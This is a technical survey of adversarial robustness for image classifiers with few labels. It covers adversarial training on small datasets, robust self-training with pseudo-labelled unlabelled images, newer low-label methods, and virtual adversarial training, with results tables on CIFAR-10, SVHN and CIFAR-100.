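Clarysse and colleagues found the pattern they describe when they trained four networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class, and let the attacker black out any square of 2 by 2 pixels. They tried every position of the square during testing.

| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
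| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

Each arrow runs from standard to adversarial training. Adversarial training made all four networks less susceptible, but it raised standard error by eight or nine points and robust error by two to eight. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training lowered susceptibility further but raised robust error, which goes against the usual advice to train against the strongest available attack. With larger subsets, adversarial training gave lower robust error than standard training.

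Another experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or blur it as if it were moving. Against lighting changes, adversarial training raised robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. Against blur, it raised robust error with 20 images and lowered it with 50. The effect remained when both adversarial and standard training were stopped early. With 20 images and the lighting attack, average robust error was then 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for standard training.

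These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the thresholds of 50 and 200 images don't apply to networks trained from random weights. In the comparisons across sample sizes, the published version of *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* reports that standard training has an error below 10% on unperturbed images even with the smallest training set, so the harm isn't limited to classifiers that have failed to learn the task.

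Clarysse and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell two hand gestures apart from 300 infrared pictures, with square masks as the attack. Larger training masks gave higher robust error, and the adversarially trained classifiers put more weight on the background around the hand. The model predicts this when training hides part of the signal and the remaining differences between a small number of pictures are accidental.

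The result doesn't extend to the perturbations used in most research on robustness. Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robust accuracy even with few images when the attacker could make small changes to every pixel, limited either in each colour value or in total length. The linear model suggests that this is because an attacker who can change every feature gains most from the many small weights on noise, so training against that attacker reduces those weights. Training against an attacker who can change only the signal doesn't push them down in this way.

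These experiments all used only labelled images. A semi-supervised learner could use unlabelled images to learn that the accidental differences among 20 labelled birds don't hold in general, and might avoid the harm. Clarysse and colleagues doubt that the usual remedies would work, because a directed attack weakens every feature relevant to the class, but they left the question to future experiments.

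## Robust training with unlabelled images and few labels

In the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, robustness requires many more examples than accuracy, but the extra examples do not need labels. Several groups noticed this in 2019 and used unlabelled images to make classifiers more robust. Their methods worked well, but mostly with thousands of labels. Whether they still work with a few dozen depends mainly on how often a classifier assigns the wrong classes to the unlabelled images.

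### What unlabelled images can measure

Susceptibility is the part of the bound on robust error that needs no labels, so it can be measured precisely on a large set of unlabelled images. For a fixed classifier, a share $q$ measured on $m$ new images has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. A susceptibility of 40% measured on 500,000 unlabelled images therefore has a sampling error of about 0.07 percentage points, while a 15% error rate on clean images, measured with 40 labelled images, has a sampling error of about 5.6 points.

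Uesato and colleagues tried two ways of using unlabelled images to reduce susceptibility. With online targets, the network's current prediction on an unlabelled image is the target for a perturbed copy of that image, as in the second term of TRADES. With fixed targets, a separate standard model assigns each unlabelled image a pseudo-label once, and the robust network trains on perturbed copies of the image with that pseudo-label. Their most accurate method, UAT++, uses both.

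### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues developed the fixed-target idea independently, under the name robust self-training:

1. Train a first model on the $n$ labelled images with the ordinary loss and no attack.
2. Let this model predict a class $\tilde y_j$ for each of the $m$ unlabelled images $\tilde x_j$.
3. Train a second network on all the images with a robust loss, using true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

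The second network minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the TRADES loss and $w$ is the weight of an unlabelled image. In their main experiment $w$ was 0.1, because each batch contained equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images and there were ten times as many unlabelled ones.

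Ordinary self-training uses the same training method in both stages. Here, only the second model is trained to be robust, using the attack in step 3. The first model only has to classify unmodified images correctly, so it does not need to be robust, and robust training would make it less accurate.

### Why wrong pseudo-labels can be harmless

Carmon and colleagues prove that the procedure works in the two-cloud model. Let $\mu$ be the centre of the positive cloud and $-\mu$ the centre of the negative one. The first classifier is the average of $yx$ over the labelled examples, and the second is the same average over the unlabelled examples with pseudo-labels:

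$$w_2 = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \tilde y_j \tilde x_j = \Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \tilde y_j y_j\Big)\mu + \text{noise}.$$

The product $\tilde y_j y_j$ is $+1$ for a correct pseudo-label and $-1$ for a wrong one. If a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the bracket is about $1-2p$. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore shrink the signal but don't reverse it if $p$ is below one half. The length of $w_2$ has no effect on its predictions.

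The shrinkage makes the noise relatively larger. To a first approximation, $m$ pseudo-labelled examples are worth $(1-2p)^2 m$ correctly labelled ones, where $p$ is the fraction of pseudo-labels that are wrong. Each pseudo-labelled example is worth 0.64 of a correctly labelled one when 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, 0.16 when 30% are wrong, and 0.01 when 45% are wrong.

The theorem assumes that the first model has $n_0$ labelled examples, enough to bring its expected standard error to at most one third, which is clearly better than chance. In high enough dimensions, these examples and $288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d\,n_0}$ unlabelled ones give an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. The corresponding bound for labelled data alone is $4\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d\,n_0}$ examples. By these bounds, self-training needs up to 72 times as many inputs but far fewer labels. The proof still holds if up to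 five in twelve pseudo-labels are wrong.

But the errors in the pseudo-labels depend on the noise in the first classifier, so $w_2$ retains some of that noise however many unlabelled examples there are. In the earlier example with 10,000 features and a budget of 0.5, if the noise is raised from 6 to 13.8, one labelled example gives a first classifier with about 30% standard error. With unlimited unlabelled examples, the signal in $w_2$ has length 40 and the leftover noise has length 9.6. This leftover noise is spread over so many features that robust accuracy is still about 99.98%, almost the best possible at this noise level.

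Two other results start from a single label. Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled example and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones bring robust error to 1%, provided that $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/32$. For 10,000 features, this limits the noise to 0.31. The first classifier is almost never wrong at that level, so the theorem does not cover poor pseudo-labels. Zhai and colleagues do not use pseudo-labels. They find the direction in which the unlabelled examples vary most, which is the line joining the two clouds, and use the one label only to decide which end is positive. Their method needs a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $d$ and assumes that the difference between the classes is the main source of variation in the data.

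The tolerance for pseudo-label errors in Carmon and colleagues' theorem depends on the learner being an average, so it may not extend to neural networks. The pseudo-labels are the first classifier's predictions, so in the noisy example, a linear learner that fitted all of them over the whole distribution would reproduce that classifier and its 30% standard error. Large networks can fit their training labels, and Uesato and colleagues expect that, with enough unlabelled images, training on fixed targets yields a smoothed version of the first model that agrees with it on unmodified images.

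### Robustness at no cost in linear regression

Raghunathan and colleagues prove a theorem about the loss of standard accuracy in the setting of their three-feature example, where targets are noiseless and perturbations are consistent. The learner also has unlimited unlabelled inputs, so it knows how much the data vary in each direction.

Their version of robust self-training considers only weights that fit every labelled example exactly and whose predictions no allowed perturbation changes. From these, it picks the weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's. By the theorem, the resulting model has no higher standard error than the first model, and its robust error equals its standard error.

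Standard error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the true weights on unmodified inputs, so it can be treated as a squared distance between the two sets of weights. Robust self-training moves the first model to the nearest weights, by this distance, that satisfy all the constraints. When the constraints are linear, this move cannot increase the distance to any other weights that satisfy them. The true weights satisfy them, so the move cannot increase standard error.

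In the three-feature example with variances 1 and 9, fitting the extra example with the minimum-norm solution raised standard error from 1 to 2.5. Robust self-training also makes the first two weights sum to 1, but it minimises $w_1^2 + 9w_2^2$, which gives $(0.9, 0.1)$ and an error of $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1$. It can tell from the unlabelled inputs that a mistake in the second weight adds nine times as much error as an equal mistake in the first, so it applies almost all of the correction to the first weight.

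The theorem assumes that the first model fits the labelled examples exactly. That model need not be accurate, but the guarantee is only relative to it, so if it is poor, the robust model can be equally poor. In the staircase example, pseudo-labels from the straight line keep the robust curve from levelling off where the labelled examples end. Pseudo-labels from a worse first model would pull the curve to the wrong height just as strongly.

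### Experiments with many labels

The first experiments confirmed that unlabelled images help, but most of them used many labels. Each arrow in the table points from the result of robust training on the labelled images alone to the result with the unlabelled images added.

| Study and data set | Labelled | Unlabelled | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 84.9% → 89.7% | 55.4% → 62.5% |
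| Raghunathan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 87.3% → 91.8% | 45.8% → 58.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 84.9% → 85.9% | 52.6% → 53.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 94.7% → 97.1% | 75.3% → 86.0% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 73.8% → 73.4% | 37.5% → 42.5% |
| Zhai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 60.6% → 60.5% | 30.5% → 33.5% |

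The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for SVHN, where it was 4/255. The attacks differed in strength, so robust accuracies are comparable only within a row. In four of the six rows, the researchers kept every label in the standard training set and added unlabelled images, so "semi-supervised" there does not mean that labels were scarce.

Robust self-training can improve standard accuracy as well as robustness. In experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, it recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of standard accuracy lost through adversarial training, whereas in the regression theorem it removes the whole loss. With smaller budgets, it gave lower standard error than standard training at every training-set size they tried, and the improvement was about three times as large for small training sets as for large ones. However, the standard networks in that comparison were trained without unlabelled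 images, and ordinary self-training would have improved them too.

Uesato and colleagues also tested training with fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and giving those images their true labels raised it only to 55.5%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, 60,000 unlabelled images and a perturbation budget of 0.01, the three figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. Adding the images without labels therefore achieved 94% of the gain from adding them with labels on CIFAR-10, and 91% on SVHN. The paper's own figures of 97.6% and 97.9% appear to be ratios of the accuracies, not of the gains. The team also set aside 10,000 training images for validation, so the project used many more labels in total than 4,000 or 1,000.

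Carmon and colleagues removed labels from CIFAR-10 while keeping the total number of images fixed. With 8,000 labels, robust self-training matched the best fully supervised robust accuracy of the time, and with 2,000 it was only about two points lower. But a classifier trained on all 50,000 labels had chosen the 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, most of which show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This made the extra images relevant and roughly balanced across the classes. Someone with only 2,000 labels could not have selected them as well.

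Unlabelled images do not all have to be relevant to improve robustness. When Carmon and colleagues mixed in random web images, robust accuracy still improved noticeably with only half the images relevant. Entirely irrelevant images did not harm adversarial training, but they brought almost no gain. Relevance mattered more in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled images, robust accuracy was 48.6% with web images and 54.1% with CIFAR-10 images. With all 50,000 labels, increasing the number of web images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered standard accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3% and robust accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%, which they attributed to irrelevant images in the larger set.

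Distorting the labelled images further did not make up for the lack of new ones. Carmon and colleagues' baseline without unlabelled images had 47.5% robust accuracy. Blanking out random patches raised this to 51.2%, while AutoAugment, a learned mixture of strong distortions, gave 47.4%. Both techniques improve standard training considerably.

Fixed pseudo-labels also worked better than the robust network's own changing predictions. Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same 550,000 images, applying the TRADES penalty to the unlabelled images but giving them no pseudo-labels. It reached 83.2% standard and 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 89.7% and 62.5% for robust self-training. One explanation they offer is that a robust network never becomes accurate enough on unmodified images to provide good training targets for itself. This may also be why Zhai and colleagues saw small gains,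 since their pseudo-labels came from the current robust network, which had a standard accuracy of about 60% with 5,000 labels.

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, but Carmon and colleagues also obtained a guaranteed figure. They trained a network to give stable predictions under random noise, then classified each image by a majority vote over many noisy copies. This technique, called randomised smoothing, comes with a proof of robustness. At the small budget of 2/255, the unlabelled images raised standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7% and guaranteed robust accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%, so the benefit is not an artefact of weak attacks.

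### Methods for scarce labels

Later researchers kept the structure of robust self-training but improved the first model. In the original procedure, this model is trained only on the labelled images, although the unlabelled ones could improve its pseudo-labels. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) trained the first model with FixMatch, which uses both. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, its standard accuracy was 95.87%, compared with 81.82% for a network trained on the labelled images alone.

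They made two further changes. The robust network learns from the first model's full set of class probabilities instead of a single class, so a doubtful pseudo-label carries its doubt with it. This raised robust accuracy from 50.02% to 51.72%. They also gave each unlabelled image its own weight in the stability penalty:

$$w(x) = \tfrac12\sum_c q_c(x)\,p_c(x) + \tfrac12\Big(1 - \sum_c q_c(x)\,p_c(x')\Big),$$

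where $q_c$ is the first model's probability for class $c$, $p_c$ is the robust network's, and $x'$ is the attacked image. Suppose the first model is certain that an image shows a cat. If the robust network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.2 after it, the weight is 0.85. If it gives 0.1 both times, the weight is 0.5.

The weighting reduces how much TRADES rewards stable but wrong predictions. It approximately restores the condition that only images the classifier gets right should count, but it uses the first model's probabilities in place of the labels, so the weight is only as good as the first model.

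Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, changed the attack used in training because a full-strength perturbation can push an image far past the class boundary, which distorts the boundary more than necessary. They moved the attacked image back towards the original until the network scored a wrong class above the correct one by only a set margin, using a binary search to find that point without another attack. They also varied the upper limit on the perturbation during training, raising it from zero to 10/255 and then settling at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the two changes together raised the standard accuracy of robust self-training from 82.65% to 83.31% and its robust accuracy from 50.68% to 51.21%.

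In the next table, robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. "Weighting" is the method of Yang, Kong and Kim, and "interpolation" that of Ye, Kannan and Prasanna. FixMatch without robust training shows how well a classifier can do with the same labels when robustness isn't a goal.

| Data set and labels | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
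| CIFAR-10, 500 | Weighting | 82.93% | 50.76% | Yang, Kong and Kim |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | FixMatch, not robust | 95.08% | 0.00% | Ye and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Robust self-training, first model from labels only | 79.77% | 46.69% | Yang, Kong and Kim |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Robust self-training, FixMatch first model | 83.41% | 49.32% | Yang, Kong and Kim |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Weighting | 84.56% | 51.72% | Yang, Kong and Kim |
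| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Weighting and interpolation | 84.61% | 52.00% | Ye and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | TRADES | 83.90% | 51.72% | Yang, Kong and Kim |
| SVHN, 100 | Weighting | 80.09% | 48.69% | Yang, Kong and Kim |
| SVHN, 1,000 | FixMatch, not robust | 97.40% | 0.00% | Ye and colleagues |
| SVHN, 1,000 | Weighting and interpolation | 93.68% | 53.21% | Ye and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | Weighting | 33.65% | 16.77% | Yang, Kong and Kim |
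| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | FixMatch, not robust | 59.72% | 0.00% | Ye and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | Weighting and interpolation | 53.99% | 25.79% | Ye and colleagues |

With 4,000 labels, a robust network can match TRADES with all 50,000. On CIFAR-10, its standard accuracy is then 10 or 11 points below FixMatch's. With every label, the gap between standard and robust training for networks of the same design was 12 points with TRADES (96.0% against 83.9%) and 9 points with the weighting method (87.0%). Cutting the labels by 92% therefore widened the gap by about two points for the weighting method, and not at all compared with TRADES. At 500 labels the gap is about 12 points, if FixMatch is as accurate there as Sohn and colleagues found it at 250. These figures don't support the idea that robust training must lose much more standard accuracy when labels are scarce, at least down to 50 labels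 per class on CIFAR-10.

Most of the differences among the newer methods are small. When Ye and colleagues gave every method pseudo-labels from FixMatch, plain robust self-training reached 50.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points below their best result. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly more robust than the weighting method, at 26.18% against 25.10%. The choice of training epoch may also inflate some results. Yang, Kong and Kim say in one part of their paper that they chose the epoch by robust accuracy on the test set, and in another that they used a validation set. Either choice uses labels outside the stated budget.

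The attack used for testing matters more. Ye and colleagues' version of robust self-training had a robust accuracy of 63.72% under a 10-step attack but 50.68% under AutoAttack. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, ARMOURED, an earlier semi-supervised method that trains several diverse networks together, fell from 55.12% under a 7-step attack to 35.24% under AutoAttack. Yang, Kong and Kim attribute this drop to gradient masking, in which a network gives the attack misleading gradients without becoming robust.

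In *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) argue that ordinary attacks disturb only some of the fragile features in an image, so a network can keep relying on the rest. Their attack aims both to change the prediction and to make the network's internal representation of an image unlike those of other images predicted to be in the same class. Using predicted classes means this step needs no labels, but wrong predictions affect it. Pseudo-labels for the ordinary loss come from Mean Teacher. The experiments use 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The paper's error bound includes the loss on pseudo-labelled images but has no term for wrong pseudo-labels. This omission matters little when the model that supplies the pseudo-labels is accurate, but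 at 40 labels, going by Mean Teacher's accuracy in *RSI-Atlas*, about three quarters of them would be wrong.

### When the first model is wrong

A small example shows what wrong pseudo-labels can cost. Suppose a robust network copies its first model on all unmodified images, and an attack changes 40% of the predictions that were right. Out of 1,000 test images:

| Wrong pseudo-labels | Right before the attack | Lost to the attack | Still right under attack |
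|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 380 | 570 |
| 20% | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 300 |

Each percentage point of pseudo-label error lowers standard accuracy by one point and robust accuracy by 0.6 points. More unlabelled images can reduce the 40% lost to attacks, but not the pseudo-label error. If the first model has 20% error, even a perfectly stable copy of it has a robust accuracy of only 80%. Robust training also makes each mistake harder to correct, because the network learns the wrong class for every version of the image within the perturbation budget.

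Yang, Kong and Kim's results show when copying limits the robust network. They ran robust self-training with first models trained only on the labelled images, and their own method with first models trained using FixMatch. All the figures are standard accuracies. STL-10 is another ten-class set of photographs.

| Data set and labels | First model, labels only | Robust network trained from it | First model, FixMatch | Robust network trained from it |
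|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 81.82% | 79.77% | 95.87% | 84.56% |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 45.96% | 47.36% | 64.82% | 54.25% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 83.50% | 86.47% | 97.11% | 91.86% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 56.60% | 60.81% | 92.46% | 89.61% |

When the first model learned from the labels alone, the robust network's accuracy was within about four points of that model's on every data set, and so close to the accuracy of its pseudo-labels. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the robust network was 11 points less accurate than its first model, about level with TRADES trained on all the true labels. The difficulty of robust training now limited accuracy more than pseudo-label errors did. On STL-10, where the first model improved most, robust accuracy rose from 34.0% to 70.0%.

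Other experiments, however, found that true labels hardly improve on pseudo-labels. In Carmon and colleagues' SVHN experiment, replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels raised robust accuracy only from 86.0% to 86.4%. But the model that produced the pseudo-labels had learned from 73,000 labels, and only 1.6% of its pseudo-labels were wrong, so there was little to correct. Uesato and colleagues' experiments are a harder test because their pseudo-labelling models had only 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. True labels still added only 1.4 and 1.8 points, respectively.

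Uesato and colleagues also varied the pseudo-label error directly by training initial models on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 labels. These models had error rates from 48% down to 7%, and the researchers used each one to label 16,000 other images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. At 48% it was lower, but still 6.3 points above robust training without unlabelled images. The same errors hurt standard training much more, which lost about 0.78 points of standard accuracy for each point of pseudo-label error. Their explanation is that the network mainly uses unlabelled images to learn where its predictions should be stable, and it can still learn this from an image with the wrong label.

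Robust accuracy fell less in these tests than expected from the small example. This is probably because a first model mostly makes mistakes on ambiguous images, which a robust network would misclassify under attack anyway. Correcting those pseudo-labels improves standard accuracy more than robust accuracy. The comparison on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation only loosely. Replacing the labels-only first model with FixMatch cut pseudo-label error by 14 points, but raised the standard accuracy of robust self-training by 3.6 points and its robust accuracy by 2.6.

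The noise test does not cover very small label budgets. One of its first models had only 500 labels, but the robust network always trained on another 4,000 images with true labels, which could correct some of the first model's errors. With 40 labels in total, nothing would correct them. The error rate alone need not be too high, since FixMatch averages 13.81% error at 40 labels, compared with 18% for a network trained on 4,000 labels without unlabelled images. But the kind of error may change. With four labels per class, an unlucky draw could lead the first model to label most deer "horse". Those images would not be ambiguous ones that the robust network would misclassify anyway, and it would learn a consistent wrong answer for most of a class.

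The clearest sign of a lower limit on the number of labels comes from CIFAR-100, where halving the labels per class from 40 to 20 reduced the weighting method's standard accuracy from 54.25% to 33.65% and its robust accuracy from 25.58% to 16.77%. On CIFAR-10, an eightfold cut to 50 labels per class lowered each by less than two percentage points.

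## Virtual adversarial training as labels become scarce

Robust training from unlabelled images still works with 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10, and experimenters have tested virtual adversarial training (VAT) with as few as one per class. VAT's standard error (hereafter "error") is low with thousands of labels and very high with a few dozen. Most of the experimental evidence suggests that the cause is the kind of perturbation VAT searches over, rather than the adversarial search itself.

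### The loss and its algorithm

In the notation used for TRADES, with $\hat\theta$ for a copy of the current parameters that training treats as constant, VAT's penalty for an image $x$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+r_x)\big), \qquad r_x = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x+r)\big).$$

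Here the budget $\epsilon$ limits the total length of the perturbation, not the change in each colour value. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus $\alpha$ times the average penalty over all images. Miyato and colleagues kept $\alpha = 1$ throughout and tuned only $\epsilon$.

For each image in a batch, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
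2. Shift the image by $\xi d$, with $\xi = 10^{-6}$, and compute the gradient $g$ of the divergence with respect to the perturbation at that point.
3. Scale the gradient to the full budget: $r_x = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.
4. Compute the divergence between the prediction on $x$, held fixed, and the prediction on $x + r_x$, and update the parameters to reduce it.

As in TRADES, the search has to start slightly away from $x$. Close to $x$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sensitive the prediction is in each direction. The gradient at $\xi d$ is therefore about $\xi H d$. Multiplying $d$ by $H$ stretches it most along the most sensitive direction, so repeating the multiplication (power iteration) would eventually align $d$ with that direction.

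Multiplying $d$ by $H$ once is enough in practice. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Miyato and colleagues had errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four multiplications. They infer that one direction is far more sensitive than the rest, and warn that this need not hold for every network. The small number of classes also helps. Ten probabilities that add up to one can vary in only nine independent ways, so $H$ has at most nine sensitive directions, and a single multiplication removes the part of $d$ that lies in the roughly 3,000 others. The whole procedure takes at most three times as much computation as standard training.

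### Why class boundaries should move

A case with two classes and one feature shows what the penalty does. Suppose the log-odds of the first class are $a(x-b)$, so the boundary lies at $b$ and the prediction changes more steeply for larger $a$. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the first class, then for small $\epsilon$ the penalty is about

$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2 a^2\, p(1-p).$$

An image on the boundary, with $p = 0.5$, contributes 25 times as much to the total as one with $p = 0.99$. The total is therefore roughly a count of the images near the boundary, and training can reduce it by moving the boundary to where there are few images, which under the cluster assumption is the gap between classes.

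Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the network gave different classes to points in the same cluster, and the penalty was high along the boundary that cut through it. With further training, the boundary moved off the points, and the network gave each cluster a single class.

A smaller $a$ also lowers the penalty, because it makes every prediction less confident. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Miyato and colleagues therefore added entropy minimisation, which penalises unconfident predictions. Entropy minimisation is of little use by itself. When Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) tried it without VAT on two crescents of points, in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, the network became confident everywhere but its boundary cut through the unlabelled points, which VAT penalises.

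### Among the best methods at 4,000 labels

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced VAT in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* and tested it on MNIST and SVHN. In the 2017 version, VAT with entropy minimisation had an error of 10.55% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, compared with 11.29% for the best rival in the comparison.

Oliver and colleagues then made a fairer comparison by giving each method the same network and 1,000 tuning trials. With 4,000 labels, VAT had an error of 13.86%, or 13.13% with entropy minimisation. Mean Teacher had an error of 15.87%, pseudo-labelling 17.78%, and the same network trained on the labelled images alone 20.26%. VAT also had the lowest error on SVHN with 1,000 labels, slightly below Mean Teacher's.

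The network mattered as much as the method. A larger, heavily regularised network reached 13.4% on the same 4,000 labels without any unlabelled images.

### Error at smaller label budgets

Three groups have tested VAT with far fewer labels. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, reused the settings of Oliver and colleagues for every number of labels. *MixMatch* (2019), which introduced a new method of that name, reports results for older methods, including VAT, after retuning them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, tested VAT with as few as 10 labels in total. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

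| Experiment | Labels | VAT | Mean Teacher | Pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Sato | 4,000 | 13.68% | 15.77% | 14.78% |
| Suzuki and Sato | 1,000 | 24.23% | 33.31% | 30.42% |
| Suzuki and Sato | 500 | 30.52% | 42.96% | 41.86% |
| Suzuki and Sato | 250 | 51.12% | 50.78% | 50.20% |
| *MixMatch* | 4,000 | 11.05% | 10.36% | 16.21% |
| *MixMatch* | 500 | 26.11% | 42.01% | 40.55% |
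| *MixMatch* | 250 | 36.03% | 47.32% | 49.98% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 | 10.51% | 8.10% | 15.08% |
| Wang and colleagues | 250 | 41.03% | 37.46% | 46.49% |
| Wang and colleagues | 40 | 74.66% | 70.09% | 74.61% |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 79.81% | 76.37% | 80.21% |

In Suzuki and Sato's runs, VAT's lead was largest at 500 labels, at more than 11 percentage points, but disappeared at 250 labels, where VAT's error was 20 points higher than at 500. VAT was still useful at 500 labels, since Uesato and colleagues' network had an error of 48% when trained on 500 labels alone, although it was a different network from Suzuki and Sato's.

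The three experiments give different results for how VAT compares with other methods of its time. At 250 labels it is level with them in one, 11 points ahead of Mean Teacher in another and nearly four points behind in the third. These differences are larger than the variation between draws of labels, so they must come from the implementation and tuning. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from any point in training, which makes every method look better than it is.

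Newer methods have far lower error than VAT when labels are few. With 250 labels, MixMatch had an error of 11.08%, less than a third of VAT's in the same experiment. In Wang and colleagues' runs with 40 labels, MixMatch had an error of 36.19%, FixMatch 7.47% and FreeMatch 4.90%. VAT was not clearly worse than its contemporaries, which failed at about the same number of labels.

On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, VAT's error stayed fairly low until labels became very scarce. In Suzuki and Sato's experiment, it rose only from 4.28% with 8,000 labels to 7.24% with 250, while Mean Teacher's rose from 4.33% to 12.35% and pseudo-labelling's from 4.43% to 13.66%. Oliver and colleagues had already remarked on how steady VAT was on this data set. But Wang and colleagues found that its error rose from 4.33% with 250 labels to 74.75% with 40, the highest of all the methods they tested, compared with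 36.09% for Mean Teacher. VAT seems to need a minimum number of labels, which is lower for house numbers than for photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Wrong predictions as targets

One candidate explanation is a weakness that VAT shares with TRADES: it stabilises wrong predictions as firmly as right ones. Take an unlabelled picture of a cat to which the network gives 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", and suppose the worst perturbation changes this to 60% and 40%. The penalty is

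$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23.$$

Training reduces this loss by raising the probability of "dog" on the perturbed picture back towards 90%. The calculation would be the same if the picture did show a dog. Adversarial training with the true label would instead have a loss of $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ and would raise the probability of "cat". Entropy minimisation reinforces the mistake, because the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.06 if the network becomes 99% sure of "dog".

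VAT recomputes its target at every update, so the network's wrong prediction on this picture can still be corrected. If training on labelled cats corrects it, the penalty then makes the new prediction stable under small perturbations. Among 400 labelled cats, some are likely to resemble the picture closely enough to correct the prediction, but perhaps none would if there were only four.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the methods that succeed with 40 labels also train on their own mistakes. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, UDA, which uses the same kind of consistency penalty as VAT. UDA ignores predictions with confidence below 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and sharpens the rest. It would keep the 90% prediction of "dog", sharpen it to 99.6%, and train the network to give that answer for heavily distorted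 copies of the cat. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiment with 40 labels, UDA had an error of 10.62%, compared with 74.66% for VAT. Training on its own predictions evidently need not ruin a classifier if most of them are right, or become right early enough.

### How far a label can spread

VAT and UDA differ most in the perturbed images they use. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), VAT assumes that all points within a small ball around an image share its label, while UDA relies on transformations already known to work on the data set. Unlike a ball, transformations such as rotation, cropping and changes of contrast carry some information about how cats vary, because a person chose them knowing that a rotated cat is still a cat.

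Suzuki and Sato describe the limits of penalising changes in prediction only within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each image. If two images of the same class are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, their balls don't overlap, and the penalty doesn't require the network to give them the same class. If $\epsilon$ is large enough for the balls to overlap, they may also contain images of another class.

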